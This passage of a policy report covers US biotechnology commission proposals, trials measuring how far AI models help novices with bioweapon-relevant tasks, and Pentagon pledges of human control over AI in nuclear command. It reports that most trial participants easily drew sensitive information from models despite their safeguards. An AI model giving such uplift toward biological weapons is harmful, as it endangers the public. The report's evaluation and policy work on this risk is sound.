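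The report proposes softer limits on American conduct. The Pentagon would consult widely and write ethical principles for military biotechnology (3.1a), as it did for AI. The principles might cover informed consent to treatments that improve soldiers' performance, whether those treatments can be reversed, and whether soldiers' children could inherit the changes. The NSCAI had worried about human enhancement by rivals, whereas these principles would cover enhancement by the United States.

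Recommendation 2.5b would stop companies that work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using Chinese biotechnology suppliers that the US government considers a threat. The commissioners feared that such suppliers would pass American data to the Chinese government or cut off their customers in a crisis. Companies would get time to move to other suppliers.

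The budget gives a rough idea of the balance between competition and safety:

| Purpose | Five-year cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make biology predictable to engineer (4.3b) | $5 billion | 33% |
| Biological data and cloud labs (4.1a to 4.1d) | $2.025 billion | 13% |
| Biotechnology centers at national laboratories (4.3a) | $1.2 billion | 8% |
| Fund for technology startups (2.2a) | $1.065 billion | 7% |
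| Safety, security and responsibility (4.4a) | $1.04 billion | 7% |
| Everything else | $4.812 billion | 32% |

Budget shares somewhat understate the plan's emphasis on safety, since rules cost less than laboratories and some of the other spending would help against disease outbreaks of any origin. The commissioners also said they did not want to duplicate the work of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. A billion dollars for safety would be a lot for a field that agencies have neglected. The plan is weaker on what the money would cover, because it includes so little on AI models themselves.

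### What the uplift trials found

How much this omission matters depends on how much AI helps people who want to cause harm. Most of the early evidence came from tests of knowledge. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Trials with human participants, which measure AI's help more directly, have given mixed results.

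The largest effect of AI assistance was on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer problems either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

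The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which makes the result less impressive. The written questions, which make up six of the eight sets, also depend on just ten people. But the main comparison was between novices with and without AI, and even the lower bound of the confidence interval is a large effect.

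Trials that test planning are a step closer to a real attack. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies were very small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. The trials that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cited in 2026 also measured written plans.

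*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. On the main measure, finishing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

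AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI got further on average, and in one task they succeeded about six days sooner. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly harmful) to 2.62.

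The result also surprised forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict it. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rate was 12% without AI and 27% with it.

Both trials used leading models from around the middle of 2025, so the age of the models cannot explain why the results differ so much. The more likely explanation is that answering a question about a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out. People usually learn laboratory technique by watching and practicing, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Novices also struggle to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers. In the computer-based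 trial, AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them.

The novices' difficulties suggest that someone with a little training could gain more than a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This complicates the Belfer Center's view that help for beginners is the more immediate danger.

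Neither trial shows what current models can do. Developers now run their own tests before release, but these can be weak. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the company's new model helped novices plan better than an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The trial had too few participants for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with an existing one can also make each release look like a small step, even if the total help available keeps growing.

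The laboratory trial gives the commission's approach some support. If physical work stops most novices, then licensing laboratories and screening DNA orders are sensible interventions. But the same finding makes the cloud labs look riskier, because a remote-controlled laboratory does much of the physical work that novices find hard. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. The commission's cloud lab proposal does not mention checks on who uses the machines or what they make.

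### What biosecurity groups had asked for

Biosecurity specialists had raised this problem a year earlier. In January 2024 the commission's staff published a paper of policy options on AI and biology, and four organizations responded jointly that April: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology program and the Scowcroft Institute. Their comments, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), asked for strong rules on cloud labs before or alongside the creation of a national network, including verifying customers and samples and keeping logs of experiments.

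They mainly asked for mandatory testing of highly capable AI models before release. Developers would have to check whether a model could make it easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-held viruses with pandemic potential, or to create new pandemic threats. They argued that a narrow focus on these dangers would leave most AI work in biology unaffected. They also wanted careful rules for new data sets that might add to pandemic risk, and mandatory screening by every DNA supplier.

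The final report proposes national cloud labs, data standards and an office to analyze global competition, all of which resemble options in the 2024 paper. The body proposed in recommendation 4.4a partly reflects the paper's idea of an independent group to assess risks. The 49 recommendations do not include the paper's option of standards for potentially harmful algorithms, or mandatory model testing.

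Hopkins and colleagues also wrote that oversight should not be "primarily calibrated as a result of competitive analyses," though they accepted that the government should know how the United States compares with its rivals. This is a reasonable objection to the final report. Competition with China can justify faster research and safer supply chains, but it does little to show which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release, because a pandemic would harm both countries. The commissioners partly recognized this, since one of their four principles was to work with other countries on biosafety, "including China where prudent."

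One of the four groups, the Federation of American Scientists, still endorsed the final report's recommendations. Its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) praised their potential to fix poor coordination, barriers to bringing products to market, worker shortages and weak supply chains. One of the federation's directors mentioned reducing the risk of misuse, but the statement did not repeat the call for mandatory testing.

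### Progress in Congress

After the report came out, members of Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756 and S. 1387). It would carry out the report's first recommendation by creating a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, and would direct the President to run a national biotechnology initiative. The Congressional Research Service also pointed to a bill that would ban the disclosure of certain genetic information to China, which fits the commission's proposals on data. Like the screening bills, these bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by January 2027.

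The curbs on Chinese suppliers have advanced further. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, includes a version of the BIOSECURE Act. It bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "companies of concern" and restricts contractors' use of them on federal work. Lawmakers were already working on the bill before the commission reported, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

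By law, the commission was due to dissolve in October 2026, eighteen months after publishing its report. Before then, its staff wrote three discussion papers, which, according to NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025*, do not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. One is about making the government a better partner in science, including through autonomous scientific discovery. Another warns that China will further undercut American industry unless the US government acts quickly. The third offers 83 policy options for modernizing and speeding up the regulation of biotechnology products, from medicines to genetically engineered animals.

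## Pentagon commitments on AI in nuclear command and control

US policy on AI and nuclear weapons consists mostly of promises about the government's own conduct, whereas the rules on DNA orders and laboratories concern what other people might do with AI. The NSCAI asked for a public pledge that only humans would authorize nuclear use, and the Pentagon made one in 2022. Congress and the Trump administration have since written their own versions, with different wording. The differences matter because the military wants to use AI for many tasks just before or after the President's decision.

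### AI in the five functions

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of carrying them out. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives the official definitions and notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

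Force management, which covers the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces, has fairly ordinary uses for AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using it to predict when NC3 systems will need maintenance. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests that AI could also help the Pentagon continuously evaluate people who work with nuclear weapons, by flagging signs of trouble, such as money problems or crimes, for a human to review.

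Nuclear planning means preparing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. AI might help by finding the best route for a cruise missile. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wanted AI to speed up this kind of work. In November 2024 he said that if a President asked how to carry out an order, it would be much nicer to come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He added that Strategic Command would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

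Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. It includes early warning of a missile attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that existing warning systems track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

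In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued a request for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It sought software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, within five seconds of the data arriving and preferably within two. The software would attach a confidence score to each alert and support human analysts, processes that a human only supervises, or "automated workflows." *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as missile defense, while Agahi discusses it as part of the move toward AI in nuclear warning. Agahi's reading is plausible, since the same satellites and radars can serve both purposes, but DIU did not mention nuclear command and control and has not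 said that the software would inform nuclear decisions.

Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that lead up to an order. Cotton said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations when time is short. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to human authority.

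Force direction means carrying out a decision, including a decision to stop. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces, arguing that a human operator could not tell which of many channels an enemy had compromised. Neuman also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data were right. These two positions are in tension, because an operator who cannot tell which channels are safe is poorly placed to check the software's choice.

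Most of this still seems to be proposed or in development. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That was probably too strong, since Neuman had already said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. But Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it was adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity.

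### Four versions of the promise

The Arms Control Association has collected the official wordings of the commitments. Two come from papers for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where governments discuss how well countries are following the treaty.

| Text | Human role | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper with Britain and France for the NPT conference, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
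| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start and end nuclear use |
| Section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions" | "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
| US report for the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |

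The joint paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out, so its commitment applies equally to older kinds of automation. In the posture review, the Pentagon replaced "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop," a phrase it had defined in 2012 for weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorized. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can engage targets without waiting for authorization, but an operator can intervene to stop it. The definition works for a missile but is hard to apply to software that filters radar data before anyone sees it.

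Section 1638 is the only one of the four in statute, and also the narrowest. Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the President's decisions. "Positive" presumably means that a person has to act, not merely fail to object, so a machine that launched missiles unless somebody canceled the order would violate the principle. But the clause does not cover the information that reaches the President. An AI system could assess an apparent attack and recommend a response to the President, with no analyst reviewing its work, and still comply with the clause as long as humans made the decision and carried out the order.

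The other three versions also cover "informing" and seem to rule out such a system, but they are declaratory policy, which a President can change without Congress. The statute is harder to undo, although it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and the clause on human action sets no penalty.

The Trump administration's version also leaves out "all actions critical to." The 2022 wording required a human for each critical action. The 2026 wording could mean only that a human must take part somewhere in informing the President, which almost any arrangement would satisfy. But officials can no longer exempt a step by deciding it isn't critical. The Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation of the old one, and the change may just be loose drafting.

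The United States also dropped a nuclear commitment from another document, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Shanahan, the State Department's original draft contained a clause on human control nearly identical to the one in the joint paper. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The clause reappeared in the 2024 "Blueprint for Action," which the United States endorsed.

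### A false alarm, with invented numbers

Lin describes a command chain in which AI does everything from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is technically in the loop but has no other information on which to base a decision.

Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose a warning system examines suspicious events, and 1 in 10,000 of them is a real attack. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of the other events. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

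(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

In a million such events there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, because there are so many more harmless events than attacks. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

If AI reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 50%. Better detection could not achieve this, because catching every attack at the original false-alarm rate would leave that chance at about 9%. Work such as Northrop Grumman's is therefore aimed at the right problem. Agahi also suggests reducing false alarms by comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and by looking for patterns that suggest a faulty sensor.

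Even with the improved system, about half of all alarms would be false. An officer who knew only that it misjudged one harmless event in 10,000 might think an alarm was almost certainly real. People also tend to trust a machine's conclusions too much, which researchers call automation bias, and Shanahan expects this to be worse in a crisis, when people are stressed and short of time.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. At the original error rates, if two sensors of the same quality err independently and both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 99%. But if one AI system processes both signals, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and the second would add little. A human who sees only the system's summary would also add little. This is the practical reason to include "informing" in the promise, because a person who can look at other evidence may catch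 an error that someone who only gives final approval would miss.

In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working US nuclear command computer, which produced a false warning of attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the warning as real, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real attack. A system with its own connection to the sensors might have detected that they showed no attack, but only if its designers had anticipated that the main data feed could be fake.

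Detecting a launch is also different from recognizing an attack. Militaries can test software on many real missile launches, but they have no comparable record of nuclear attacks. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

### Limits on particular uses

Lin prefers to judge AI by the job it would do. A use is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if companies already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output and can check it against the facts. Risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and a separate safeguard can contain the damage from a failure. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. Recommending a response to an apparent attack meets few of them, because there is little time and no clear right answer to check against.

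The time leaders have to assess a warning depends on policy as well as technology. If a country plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, its leaders may have only minutes. Lin points out that eliminating silo-based missiles would reduce this pressure, but he takes no position on whether the United States should do so. Faster AI could leave leaders more of those minutes to think. It could also encourage planners to expect a quicker answer, which none of the four promises addresses.

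The promises also don't cover AI outside the nuclear chain of command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that AI for tracking another country's nuclear forces could set off an arms race. If a country feared that a rival could find its submarines or mobile launchers, it might build more weapons to make sure it could still retaliate. Lin and Shanahan worry that such tracking could also make a first strike more tempting. These dangers would remain even if humans made every launch decision on both sides.

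Shanahan worries most about AI in ordinary intelligence and military systems whose output eventually reaches nuclear planners. A language model might shape an assessment that later enters a nuclear briefing without any mention of the model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This seems a modest and useful rule, because a President can't account for a tool's possible errors without knowing that someone used it.

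Experts at a Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) adds that no agreed way existed to compare an AI proposal with other changes that might have the same effect. For example, a new radar or a change in doctrine might reduce false alarms as effectively as new software.

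In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding commitment and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and undergo independent audits.

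Lin doubts that international limits of this kind would work. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Inspectors would have the same problem reading code that the NSCAI raised about autonomous weapons, and a government could disguise what the code was for. This is a serious objection to a treaty but a weaker one to domestic audits, because Congress could require the Pentagon to report on its own systems, in classified form if necessary, without cooperation from Russia or China.

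Some leaders may also want less human control. *Out of the Loop* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, argues that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective. A rival may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike, but a machine that launches automatically removes the leader's chance to back down. Survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, supported the argument. Leaders in a real crisis may behave differently from survey respondents, and Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous. Still, their argument is a reason not to assume that the risks of automation will lead every nuclear state to keep humans in control.

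### Talks with China

President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Scharre and Depp, who had called for a commitment of this kind, call it a valuable first step but say much work remains. The statement is narrower than the Pentagon's promise because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could completely automate its early warning without contradicting it.

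Trump and Xi discussed AI again during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list does not mention human control of nuclear weapons. The military memorandum could still help in a false alarm, when each side would want to know what the other was doing.

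The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his summary that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This would cover nuclear weapons, which Bessent did not mention, as well as conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than "control," and Bessent did not explain which operations count as major.

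Bessent described the agreement in remarks to CNBC, not in a written statement. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control." The account does not mention military decisions. Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's description but doesn't confirm that China agreed to it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
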